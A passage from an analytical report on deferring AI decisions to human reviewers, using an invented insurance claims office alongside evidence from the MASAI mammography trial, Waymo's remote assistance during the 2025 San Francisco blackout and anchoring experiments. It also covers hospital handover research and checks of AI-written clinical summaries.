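The best three-way router deferred 38.2% of cases. Simple training methods beat one of the formal loss functions designed for learning to defer. On two larger X-ray collections, the best three-way routers reached 98.8% and 96.9%, compared with 95.0% and 95.3% for the best two-way routers.

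These gains are large, but the evidence for them is weak. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues combined their answers and treated them as one expert's. The router therefore never had to learn how doctors' skills differ, such as one being better at fractures than another. The two larger collections had no readings by doctors who had seen AI advice. The researchers simulated those readings, along with the AI's answers, by changing some correct labels at rates chosen to resemble the first dataset. Those results therefore depend partly on the differences between readers that the researchers built into the simulation.

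The two-way router's failure on the real readings is also puzzling. The AI was better than the radiologists on some findings and worse on others, so a router that picked the better of the two for each finding should have beaten both. The researchers suspect that the router overfitted the small dataset, learning quirks of the training cases that did not carry over to new ones. If so, part of the apparent benefit of guidance may come from comparing it with an overfitted router.

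The best router used only the name of the finding, and adding the image did not help. It had learned which reader to trust for each kind of finding but could not identify difficult patients, so a hospital could put the same policy in a short table. The policy would also save less work than the 38.2% figure suggests, because if a radiologist always handles about five of the 14 findings, someone still has to open every X-ray.

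The simple version may be an advantage for a claims office. The office could compare reviewers who see the software's recommendation with reviewers who don't, on each type of claim, and show the recommendation only where it helps, without training a router. But the comparison would need real reviewers, because simulated readings can't establish how accurate people are when they have advice.

### Assigning one reader or two

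The strongest test of routing by risk is a randomised trial in which AI influenced how many people, always at least one, looked at each case. In European breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022 to either this standard procedure or screening supported by the AI system Transpara.

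*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes software that gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale its makers had set so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For the riskiest 1%, radiologists were told to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could see the risk scores from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists were to turn on these marks only after reading the images themselves.

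| MASAI | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the two years after | 82 | 93 |

In the early results, radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers, and the rate of false alarms was not significantly higher. To find out how many cancers the single readers had missed, the researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

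*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports final results of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The trial met its aim of showing that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, but the interval extends above 1, so the result is also compatible with no reduction or a modest increase. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the aggressive types (43 against 59), though Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as description.

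Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figures need careful reading because screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, many of the extra cancers would probably have appeared after more than two years, or perhaps never. Screening is meant to find some cancers that early, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early tumours, which are the most likely to be harmless. Later screening rounds should show how much of the extra detection was useful.

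The trial shows that an organisation can concentrate people's attention on risky cases without a detectable loss of safety, at least when every case still has one expert reader. It does not show that the routing caused the gains, because the AI group also had risk scores on screen and marks on suspicious images, and the trial tested all of these together. It also does not support removing the last reader, as Gommers said when the results came out. The trial took place in one country with one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and ecancer adds that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to introduce the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

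Whoever sets the cut-off will have to watch it when the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares an older and a newer version of a commercial system on past examinations. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% with the older one. For interval cancers, the share was about 45% with both versions. If only examinations scoring 10 went to a second reader, more of the screen-detected cancers would have been read by two people after the update, but over half of the interval cancers would still have had a single reader.

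## Matching the flow of exceptions to the people available

The cost threshold assumes that a reviewer can take each claim immediately. Even if it makes the right decision for each claim considered alone, it can send reviewers more work than they can finish. Each new flag then delays the claims behind it, and the formula leaves out the cost of that delay.

### How a backlog builds

The invented claims office flags 1,200 claims over an eight-hour day, an arrival rate of 150 an hour. If each review takes four minutes (the handling time), a reviewer can finish 15 an hour, so the flags keep ten reviewers fully busy. Utilisation is the share of the reviewers' time that the work takes up:

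$$\text{utilisation} = \frac{\text{arrival rate} \times \text{handling time}}{\text{number of reviewers}}$$

Ten reviewers would not be enough, because their utilisation would be 100%. Claims arrive unevenly, and some take longer than others. If the reviewers have nothing to do for ten minutes in the morning, they can't make up the time later, because the rest of the day is already full. The table gives the average wait before a review starts, calculated with Erlang C, a standard queueing formula which assumes that claims arrive independently and that handling times vary randomly around the average.

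| Reviewers (invented office) | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 11 | 91% | 2 minutes 44 seconds |
| 12 | 83% | 54 seconds |
| 14 | 71% | 10 seconds |

With twelve reviewers, the office can handle 180 flagged claims an hour and few customers wait long. It can check this without timing anyone by using Little's law, which holds for any queue that is stable over the long run. The average number of open claims, *N*, equals the arrival rate, *λ*, times the average time *W* from flag to decision:

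$$N = \lambda W$$

At 150 claims an hour and just under five minutes each, about 12 claims should be open at any moment. If the office finds 75 open on average, claims are taking half an hour.

Now suppose that flags double to 300 an hour for four hours. The twelve reviewers fall behind by 120 claims an hour, and 480 are waiting when the surge ends. Flags then return to 150 an hour, so the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only 30 claims an hour. Clearing it takes 16 working hours, so a one-morning surge delays claims until midday on the third day. Staffing closer to the average load, with eleven reviewers, would save one salary, but the backlog would reach 540 and take 36 hours to clear.

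This also raises the cost of a flag. A claim flagged just as the surge ends waits 2 hours 40 minutes and adds a 20-second delay to each of the 2,400 claims that arrive before the backlog clears, for a total of 16 hours of waiting. If the office values an hour of a customer's waiting at $2, the review costs $52 instead of $20. The threshold then rises from 3.9% to 6.0% for a $2,000 error and from 15.6% to 36.4% for a $200 error.

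### The San Francisco blackout

The short waits in the table depend on claims arriving independently, and exceptions often don't. A storm or a change in policy wording can make hundreds of cases unusual in the same way within the same hour. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights.

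Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first ask a remote agent to confirm it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog, and that slow responses added to street congestion.

According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals went dark around noon, and for some hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests to agents began to far exceed their usual volume. Response times lengthened, and some cars waited at intersections until an agent answered. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

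Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, according to the filing. Waymo at first refused to give these numbers, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The 1,593 figure counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once, so some later accounts are mistaken in describing more than 1,500 stalled cars.

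City records show that the delays also affected other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The blackout also overloaded Waymo's hotline for first responders, which people needed for reporting the effects of the first queue. Emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

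The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A backlog that outlasted the surge could explain this, but so could the crowded streets. The city's records also suggest more trouble in the early hours than Waymo's timeline does. When firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, they had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake. At a City Hall hearing in March, Waymo said it did not immediately cancel trips in progress because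 it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported. That is a good reason to let current trips finish, but a weaker reason to accept new trips while the backlog grew.

Koopman seems right that the problem was fleet management. Requesting a check makes sense for one car at one dark signal, since an agent normally answers within seconds and a mistake could cause a crash. But the rule stayed the same as the number of cars that could request checks at once grew. Waymo says it adopted these checks out of caution during its early deployment and is now adjusting them to its current scale.

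### Seventy agents and an unknown number of requests

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for about 43 cars. Whether 70 is enough also depends on how often the cars request help and how long each request takes to answer.

Waymo's figures make the backlog hard to explain. If the 7,000 crossings had been spread evenly over the six hours before the suspension, or about 1,200 an hour, ten agents could have kept up even if every crossing had required a 30-second answer. So the requests probably came in a burst, took far longer than usual, or went to only a few of the agents. Cars may also have sent repeated requests, and the February staffing may not match December's.

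Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, offers another possible explanation in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He writes that the industry often has poor systems for sorting, queuing and assigning requests when they exceed capacity, which can make delays grow beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. He also noticed that some stopped cars were blocking others. In such a jam, agents who answer requests in order of arrival may clear a car to move while another car still blocks it.

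Outsiders can't choose between these explanations without the request rate. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office, states that all seven refused to say. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, answered only that the frequency varies. Waymo told the senator that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, but argued that the raw number reveals little about how well its cars drive, since they resolve most requests before an agent answers. Even if that is right, outsiders need both the normal rate and the peak to judge whether the staff could cope with another blackout.

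Waymo has since added an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says the company also described more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritising operational problems. But at the March hearing, Waymo's representative could not say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A California law gave such companies until 1 July 2026 to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds.

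### What each remedy costs

Marking a region as blacked out is the kind of remedy that takes the least work, because one person's answer replaces hundreds of identical questions. The claims office could do the same when a power cut affects a whole district. A reviewer would confirm the cause and decide how the policy applies, and the software would then use that decision for every matching claim. A mistake would affect all of those claims, so the office should have a second person check the decision and limit it to the places and dates it was meant for. The office also has to notice that the flags share a cause, which is easier if it tracks the rate of new flags for each reason as well as the total.

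Priority by harm of delay puts the most urgent claims first. If a quarter of the flagged claims are urgent, like the one for the child's medicine, reviewers can handle all of them promptly even during the surge, when 75 urgent claims arrive an hour and the office can review 180. But priority adds no capacity, so a non-urgent claim flagged as the surge ends would wait about 3 hours 20 minutes instead of 2 hours 40. In a longer surge some claims might never reach the front, so the office needs a maximum wait after which any claim becomes urgent. It also has to judge urgency separately from the chance of error, since delaying a claim that is probably right can still do harm.

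The office can also raise the threshold for review while the queue is long. To keep up with 300 flags an hour, it would have to settle 120 without review, or 480 over the four hours. If each had a 5% chance of error, 24 would be wrong. Reviewers would have corrected 18 of those but, at their usual rate, would also have changed about nine right decisions to wrong ones, so skipping review would add about nine errors overall. This calculation holds only if the error estimates are still accurate. A surge with a common cause may mean that the software is receiving a kind of claim it handles badly, and claims that normally have a 5% chance of error may now be wrong half the time. Reviewers should check some of the surge claims before the office raises the threshold for the rest. People should still review all refusals and fraud accusations, however long the queue gets.

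Reserve staff avoid that risk but cost money on quiet days. Keeping pace with 300 flags an hour takes 20 reviewers, who would be idle half the time on a normal day. Four extra reviewers on call would be cheaper. If they started an hour into the surge and stayed until the queue was empty, the backlog would peak at 300 instead of 480 and clear in 3 hours 20 minutes instead of 16 hours. They would need regular practice, for the reasons Bainbridge gave about operators who seldom take over.

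Sharing reviewers between regions works in a similar way, because reviewers with spare time in one region can help with a surge in another. Waymo's agents return to a general pool after each request, but the company assigns each request only to an agent certified for that type of task. Only a specialist team in the United States handles the most complex requests. The pool for any one kind of request may therefore be much smaller than 70 agents. Sharing also helps little when the cause of a surge affects every region, as a faulty software update would.

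If neither the flow nor the staffing can change quickly enough, the harm depends on what happens to a case while it waits. Aurora says it requires its trucks to stay safe if no remote assistant responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Smith argues that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, has not reached a safe state. Waymo's cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the agents. But during the blackout many cars were waiting for agents who were busy, so cars need a limit on how long they wait as well as a check on the connection. A stopped car also takes up space, and a blocked street may have nowhere safe to stop.

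For the claims office, a safe waiting state might be a provisional payment that lets the family replace the medicine the same day, because leaving the claim open is safe only for the insurer. The office would lose some money on claims that turn out to be invalid, but it can cap the amount.

These remedies also need rehearsal. San Francisco's agencies asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans with the city. The city had already had a small warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response.

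### Deferring to experts who are already busy

Some recent research builds the queue into the decision to defer. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that can either answer a question or send it to an expert who may already have others waiting. A wrong answer costs $c_e$. If *h* is the chance that the model's answer is right and *b* is the number of questions in the queue, the system should defer when

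$$c_e(1-h) > M(b)$$

Here *M*(*b*) is the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the extra waiting it causes later. It is an exact version of the moving threshold, so the system defers fewer questions as the queue grows. In the main experiments, a wrong answer cost 1, a review cost 0.25, each waiting question cost 0.03 per round, and the expert finished a review in 35% of rounds. If nobody ever had to wait, the system would defer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. With these waiting costs, the cut-off is at most 69%, even when the queue is empty.

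The system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. It gets the right answer to a question only if it defers the question, and only after the expert has dealt with it. If a few early results make the model look better than it is, the system stops deferring that kind of question and never gets the evidence that would correct it. KL-PBD, the method Saketos and colleagues propose, avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy still plausible given the results so far. A claims office that raises its threshold during a surge has the same problem, because it stops learning about the claims it no longer flags.

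The researchers tested the method with real answers from small Qwen models to mathematics and medical exam questions, but they simulated the queue and the expert. They measured confidence by the share of 20 answers that agreed. This was a poor guide on the medical questions, where the larger model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. A rule that treated the share as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost on those questions as the best version of KL-PBD. The same rule was competitive with the basic version on the mathematics questions, where agreement was more informative. An office with a well-calibrated confidence score may therefore gain little from the learning part and could use the queue-dependent threshold alone.

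The simulated expert is always right and works at the same average speed however long the queue is. When the queue reaches its limit of eight, the system has to give its own answer, however doubtful. The model has no way to hold a case safely until the expert is free, and it treats all errors as equally serious. Before using such a rule, a claims office would have to add a safe way to hold cases and account for some errors being worse than others.

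Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, work on a different problem, how to divide cases among several people and AI models when each may take only a fixed share. If $\mu_a(x)$ is the chance that agent *a* gets case *x* right, the best rule gives the case to whoever has the highest

$$\mu_a(x) - \lambda_a$$

where $\lambda_a$ is a "shadow price" that rises as an agent's limit gets tighter. Suppose a senior reviewer has a price of 0.08 and a junior one has a price of zero. On a vet's bill that the senior would get right 95% of the time and the junior 90%, the adjusted scores are 0.87 and 0.90, so the junior gets the case. On an antique where the chances are 90% and 70%, it goes to the senior. The scarce expert gets the cases where her advantage is greatest, which need not be the ones with the highest stakes.

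Their software learns each agent's strengths and tracks whether anyone has received more than their share of cases. In tests on simulated agents, records of people's past annotations, and AI models, it did better than assigning cases at random within the same limits, but no reviewers worked under the rule. The limits are shares of the total, averaged over a long period. If a reviewer's share is 10% and the number of cases doubles, her workload doubles, so the method would not have protected the claims office from its surge.

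Neither paper models fatigue. Wu and colleagues mention it as a reason for limiting an expert's share, but they fix the shares in advance, so an expert's share doesn't fall towards the end of a long shift. Companies rely on rules about hours and breaks instead. Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks away from their desks, and Tesla told Senator Markey that its remote operators typically do 7.5 hours of active work per shift, for at most five days in a row. Neither company says how accuracy changes over a shift. The claims office could measure this from its own records before using overtime to clear a backlog. If tired reviewers spoiled 4% of right decisions instead of 2%, the threshold for a $2,000 error would rise from 3.9% to 6.3%, and some of the claims they stayed late to review would be better left unreviewed.

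## Preparing the case file for the reviewer

So far, reviewers in the invented claims office have corrected a fixed 75% of wrong decisions and wrongly changed a fixed 2% of right ones. In a real office, both rates would depend partly on the information reviewers receive with each flagged claim. A reviewer who gets only a claim number and a proposed decision must either reconstruct the case or trust the software, and with four minutes per claim she will often trust it.

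### What the file should hold

A good case file lets someone who has never seen the case decide it. It starts with the question the reviewer needs to answer, because a flagged claim usually has only one or two doubtful points and the reviewer shouldn't have to search for them. The table shows two files the office could send with the firefighters' claim after its software has proposed refusing it.

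| Invented claim for $250 | Poor file | Good file |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Confirm refusal? | Does the policy cover this power cut, and does it cover medicine as well as food? |
| Reason for the flag | Low confidence | The weather check found no storm, and the customer gives another cause |
| Original evidence | Summary: "Freezer contents spoiled in power cut. No storm found." | The customer's full note, her photos and the policy's wording on spoilage |
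| What the system did | Not stated | Matched the policy and ran the weather and fraud checks |
| What it could not establish | Not stated | Who cut off the power, and what the medicine cost |
| Comparable past cases | None | Two claims after a gas leak shut off a street. The office paid both, but neither included medicine |
| Permitted actions | Confirm or reject | Pay all or part, make a provisional payment, ask for a receipt, refuse with a reason, or pass to a policy specialist |
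| Deadline | End of the day | The child's next dose is tomorrow morning |
| Cost of each error | Not stated | A wrong payment loses up to $250. A wrong refusal may leave a child without medicine |

Everything in the poor file is true, but it leads the reviewer towards refusal because the fact that would change her mind is in a note she hasn't seen. It also gives her no way to ask for a receipt, so if she is unsure about the medicine she has to guess.

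Software tends to leave out what it could not establish, since a log records only the checks that ran. The designers therefore have to list in advance the facts that each kind of decision needs, and have the software mark which ones it has found. Past cases in the file help reviewers treat similar customers alike, but they can also pass on an old mistake, so the file should show how the software chose the cases and whether anyone has checked their outcomes.

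A fuller file takes longer to read. If it added one minute to each review, the 150 flags an hour would need 12.5 reviewers, and the office's twelve would fall steadily behind. Reviewers would recover some of that time because they would no longer have to search for the policy wording. The office could also put the question, the deadline and the disputed evidence on the first screen and let reviewers open the rest when they need it.

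The good file leaves out the software's proposed decision. The hardest choice in designing the file is whether to show the reviewer that decision, and when.

### Telling reviewers that the system deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested two pieces of information that a reviewer might get with a deferred case, the fact that the AI had deferred and what it had predicted. They used photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, which often go off when no animal is there. An AI model separated the empty images from those with animals and deferred the roughly 1% on which it was least reliable.

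The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 different deferred images. Each person saw 20 images with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both. The researchers chose the 80 images so that the model was right on exactly half of them.

People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues think this message made people expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, though they did not measure this. Across all conditions, showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

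The loss came from images that the model had got wrong. When people saw only the model's prediction, they were right on 41.9% of these images, compared with about half in the other conditions. This is anchoring, in which a first answer pulls later judgments towards it. The effect was stronger among unconfident answers, where seeing the prediction raised agreement with the model by about 12 percentage points, compared with under 5 among confident ones.

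Compared with no message, showing people only the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model had got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it had got wrong. Bondi and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the overlap between people's errors and the model's. People already tended to agree with the model where it was right, so its advice could change few of those answers.

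Given these two figures, showing the prediction improves overall accuracy only if the model is right on more than about 63% of the cases it defers. The Serengeti model was right on 57.7% of all the images it deferred, so showing its predictions would have slightly lowered accuracy. The claims office's software is right on 87% of the claims it flags, and with the same anchoring, showing its recommendation would raise reviewers' accuracy by about three points. Reviewers would spoil fewer right decisions but miss more of the software's errors. If missing one of those errors does more than about four times as much harm as spoiling a right decision, the office would do better to hide the recommendation.

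That calculation uses numbers from a very different task, so it shows only what the office has to measure. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will carry over to other data, uses or levels of expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better when they knew the model had deferred, but their other results followed a slightly different pattern.

A later experiment with doctors gives a reason to be careful even with the note about deferral. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for written cases of acute respiratory failure, based on real ones. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition needed a different treatment. The clinicians handled three cases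 alone and then six with an AI model that scored each condition. For one randomly chosen group, the software hid the model's wrong scores, along with a few correct ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead.

| Decisions where the model's score was wrong or withheld | No AI | Score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
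| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the scores brought unneeded treatment back to its normal level but did not reduce missed treatment. Clinicians may have read a missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, even though each had first ticked a box acknowledging that it was not. They may also have thought more about the conditions whose scores they could see. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by only 2 points among those who had, but Jabbour and colleagues did not design the study to test that difference. The cases were also online exercises that did not involve patients waiting for care.

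The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because their tasks differed. In the Serengeti study, each image had a single answer, so when the software deferred, it left the whole question to a person. The clinicians saw only some of the scores and had to interpret the gaps. An insurance claim is more like the clinicians' task, because the software may settle the policy match and the amount but not the cause. If the file leaves the cause blank, a hurried reviewer could read that as "no cause found". The file should say "not assessed", and the form should require the reviewer to enter her own answer before closing the claim.

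### Explanations, and deciding before seeing the advice

An explanation of why the software proposes a refusal may not prevent anchoring, even though it gives the reviewer a chance to spot a bad reason. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), an earlier study by several members of the same medical group, tested this with 457 clinicians and the same illness. Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 if it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without the highlights and by 9.1 with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

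The explanations did not reliably help clinicians recognise a bad model, even though some of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the diagnosis. This finding covers one kind of highlighting and may not apply to other kinds of explanation. A claims reviewer may get more from a reason she can check, such as "no storm within 50 kilometres on 3 May, according to the weather service", than from a fluent paragraph that argues for refusal. She can verify the weather record and consider whether storms are the wrong thing to look for.

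The reviewer can also make a decision before she sees the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this as one of three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The others made people wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Their 199 participants swapped ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Taken together, the three designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

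*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared showing 19 veterinary radiologists an AI's reading either before or after they recorded a provisional reading of their own. Those who recorded their own reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording a reading first did not make the work slower. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people who decide first may anchor on their own answer and defend it, instead of anchoring on the AI's.

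For most flagged claims, the office could reasonably show the reviewer the question and the evidence, ask for a provisional decision, and then reveal the software's recommendation and let her change her mind. Radiologists in MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, followed a similar order for part of the software's advice, reading the images before turning on its marks. If the reviewer and the software still disagree, the office could send the claim to a second person, which would reduce the problem that Fogliato and colleagues found.

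A reviewer can sometimes still infer a hidden recommendation. Since the office sends every proposed refusal to a person, a reviewer who opens a claim marked "refusal check" knows that the software recommended refusal. A neutral question and a common queue for all flagged claims would hide this better, although a line such as "no storm found" will always give a hint. The office should also compare the two orders on its own claims, with known errors mixed in, because none of these experiments involved insurance claims. There is separate evidence on how staff behave over months of real work, including how often they follow a wrong recommendation.

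### Lessons from hospital handovers

Doctors faced the problem of preparing a case for someone new to it long before software designers did, because at every shift change they hand patients to colleagues who may never have met them. I-PASS is a structured handover named for its five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with plans for what might go wrong, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points and asks questions.

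*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) tested the I-PASS handoff program at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. Researchers counted errors across 10,740 admissions, during the six months before the hospitals trained their junior doctors in I-PASS and the six months after.

| Per 100 admissions | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS |
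|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm from errors (preventable) | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient, even though doctors covered more of the essential points.

The study had no control group, so other improvements in the same period could explain part of the change. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which is somewhat reassuring because healthier patients or less thorough counting would probably have lowered it too. Only six of the nine hospitals showed a significant reduction. The I-PASS programme also included workshops, observation with feedback and a campaign to change habits, as well as a written handover document. Copying only the headings into a template would be easiest for an office, but nobody knows how much of the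 benefit came from them.

Most case file designs leave out two parts of I-PASS, the plan for what might go wrong and the receiver's synthesis. In the firefighters' claim, the plan could cover what to do if the pharmacy receipt hasn't come by the evening, so that the claim doesn't stall after the reviewer goes home. She can't question the software's log the way a doctor questions a colleague, but for the synthesis she can state the deciding fact on the form in a sentence of her own. Writing "Firefighters cut the power" would take a few seconds, show that she had read the note, and give a later auditor more useful evidence than a ticked box.

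### What a summary leaves out

Language models can now write the summary at the top of a case file. They may invent details, but their omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page shows the reviewer that something is missing.

The best evidence again comes from medicine, where AI "scribes" listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits by other researchers in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in such notes. The paper's own check of three commercial scribes found at least one confirmed failure in 31% of 565 notes, most often missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Two of the scribes also described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

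A second model assigned to check the summary may not notice missing facts. Fox and colleagues tested checking models on pairs of notes that differed by one error, either a missing fact or an added or altered one. They counted how often a model scored the flawed note below the correct one, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight designs, the checkers did so 79–94% of the time for added or altered facts but only 50–63% for missing ones. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several runs did not produce a usable detector.

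The model did better when the researchers had it list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of correct notes. A cheaper version caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both missed omissions when the note mentioned the missing fact in passing elsewhere.

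The claims office could use the same method, checking every fact in the customer's note against the summary. This would be worth doing, but even at the better of these rates it would miss nearly two thirds of the flawed summaries. Although Fox works for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and the researchers planted the errors in the main test's notes, the large gap between added and missing facts makes the main finding fairly convincing.

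Fox and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which doctors reviewing AI notes caught omissions about as often as other errors. People may therefore be better suited than models to checking for omissions, if they have something to compare the summary with. The reviewer of the poor file has only "Freezer contents spoiled in power cut. No storm found." She can't discover the firefighters or the medicine from that, however careful she is. She needs the customer's own words, preferably next to the summary, with each statement linked to its source passage. Links alone are not enough, because a fact missing from the summary has no link.

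The reviewer would still need the original even if a person wrote the summary. Fox and colleagues compared 98 reference notes, all written by clinicians for public research collections, with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in some way that mattered.

### Waymo's narrow questions

Waymo's remote assistance gives human agents a case file they can deal with in seconds. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a specific question to an agent, who can view live video from the car's outside cameras. Agents don't watch cars continuously. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, a car may send a question even when it could confidently proceed, and the tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

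The format has most of what the reviewer of the firefighters' claim needed: one question, the original evidence and a limited set of replies. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, shows its agents the system's plan as well as what the car's sensors detect. Seeing the plan gives them a chance to notice that the system has misinterpreted the scene, but it may also anchor them, as predictions anchored the people in the Serengeti study.

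The answer is only advice, which Waymo says the car "can decide to use or reject". In the company's example, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The car's ability to reject advice is meant to protect people from an agent's mistake, but an incident in Austin, Texas, has raised doubt about whether it does.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and there was no crash. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated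 Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Senator Markey's office (2026) concluded that the case casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. More exactly, the safeguard may cover only one kind of advice. A car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect, and refuse it if a cyclist is in the way. But if the car requested help because its own reading of the lights was uncertain, it can't check the answer in the same way. Once its software treats the signals as off, it will also classify driving on as safe. The same would happen in the claims office if a reviewer wrongly recorded that a storm had caused the power cut, since every later step would follow correctly from a false fact.

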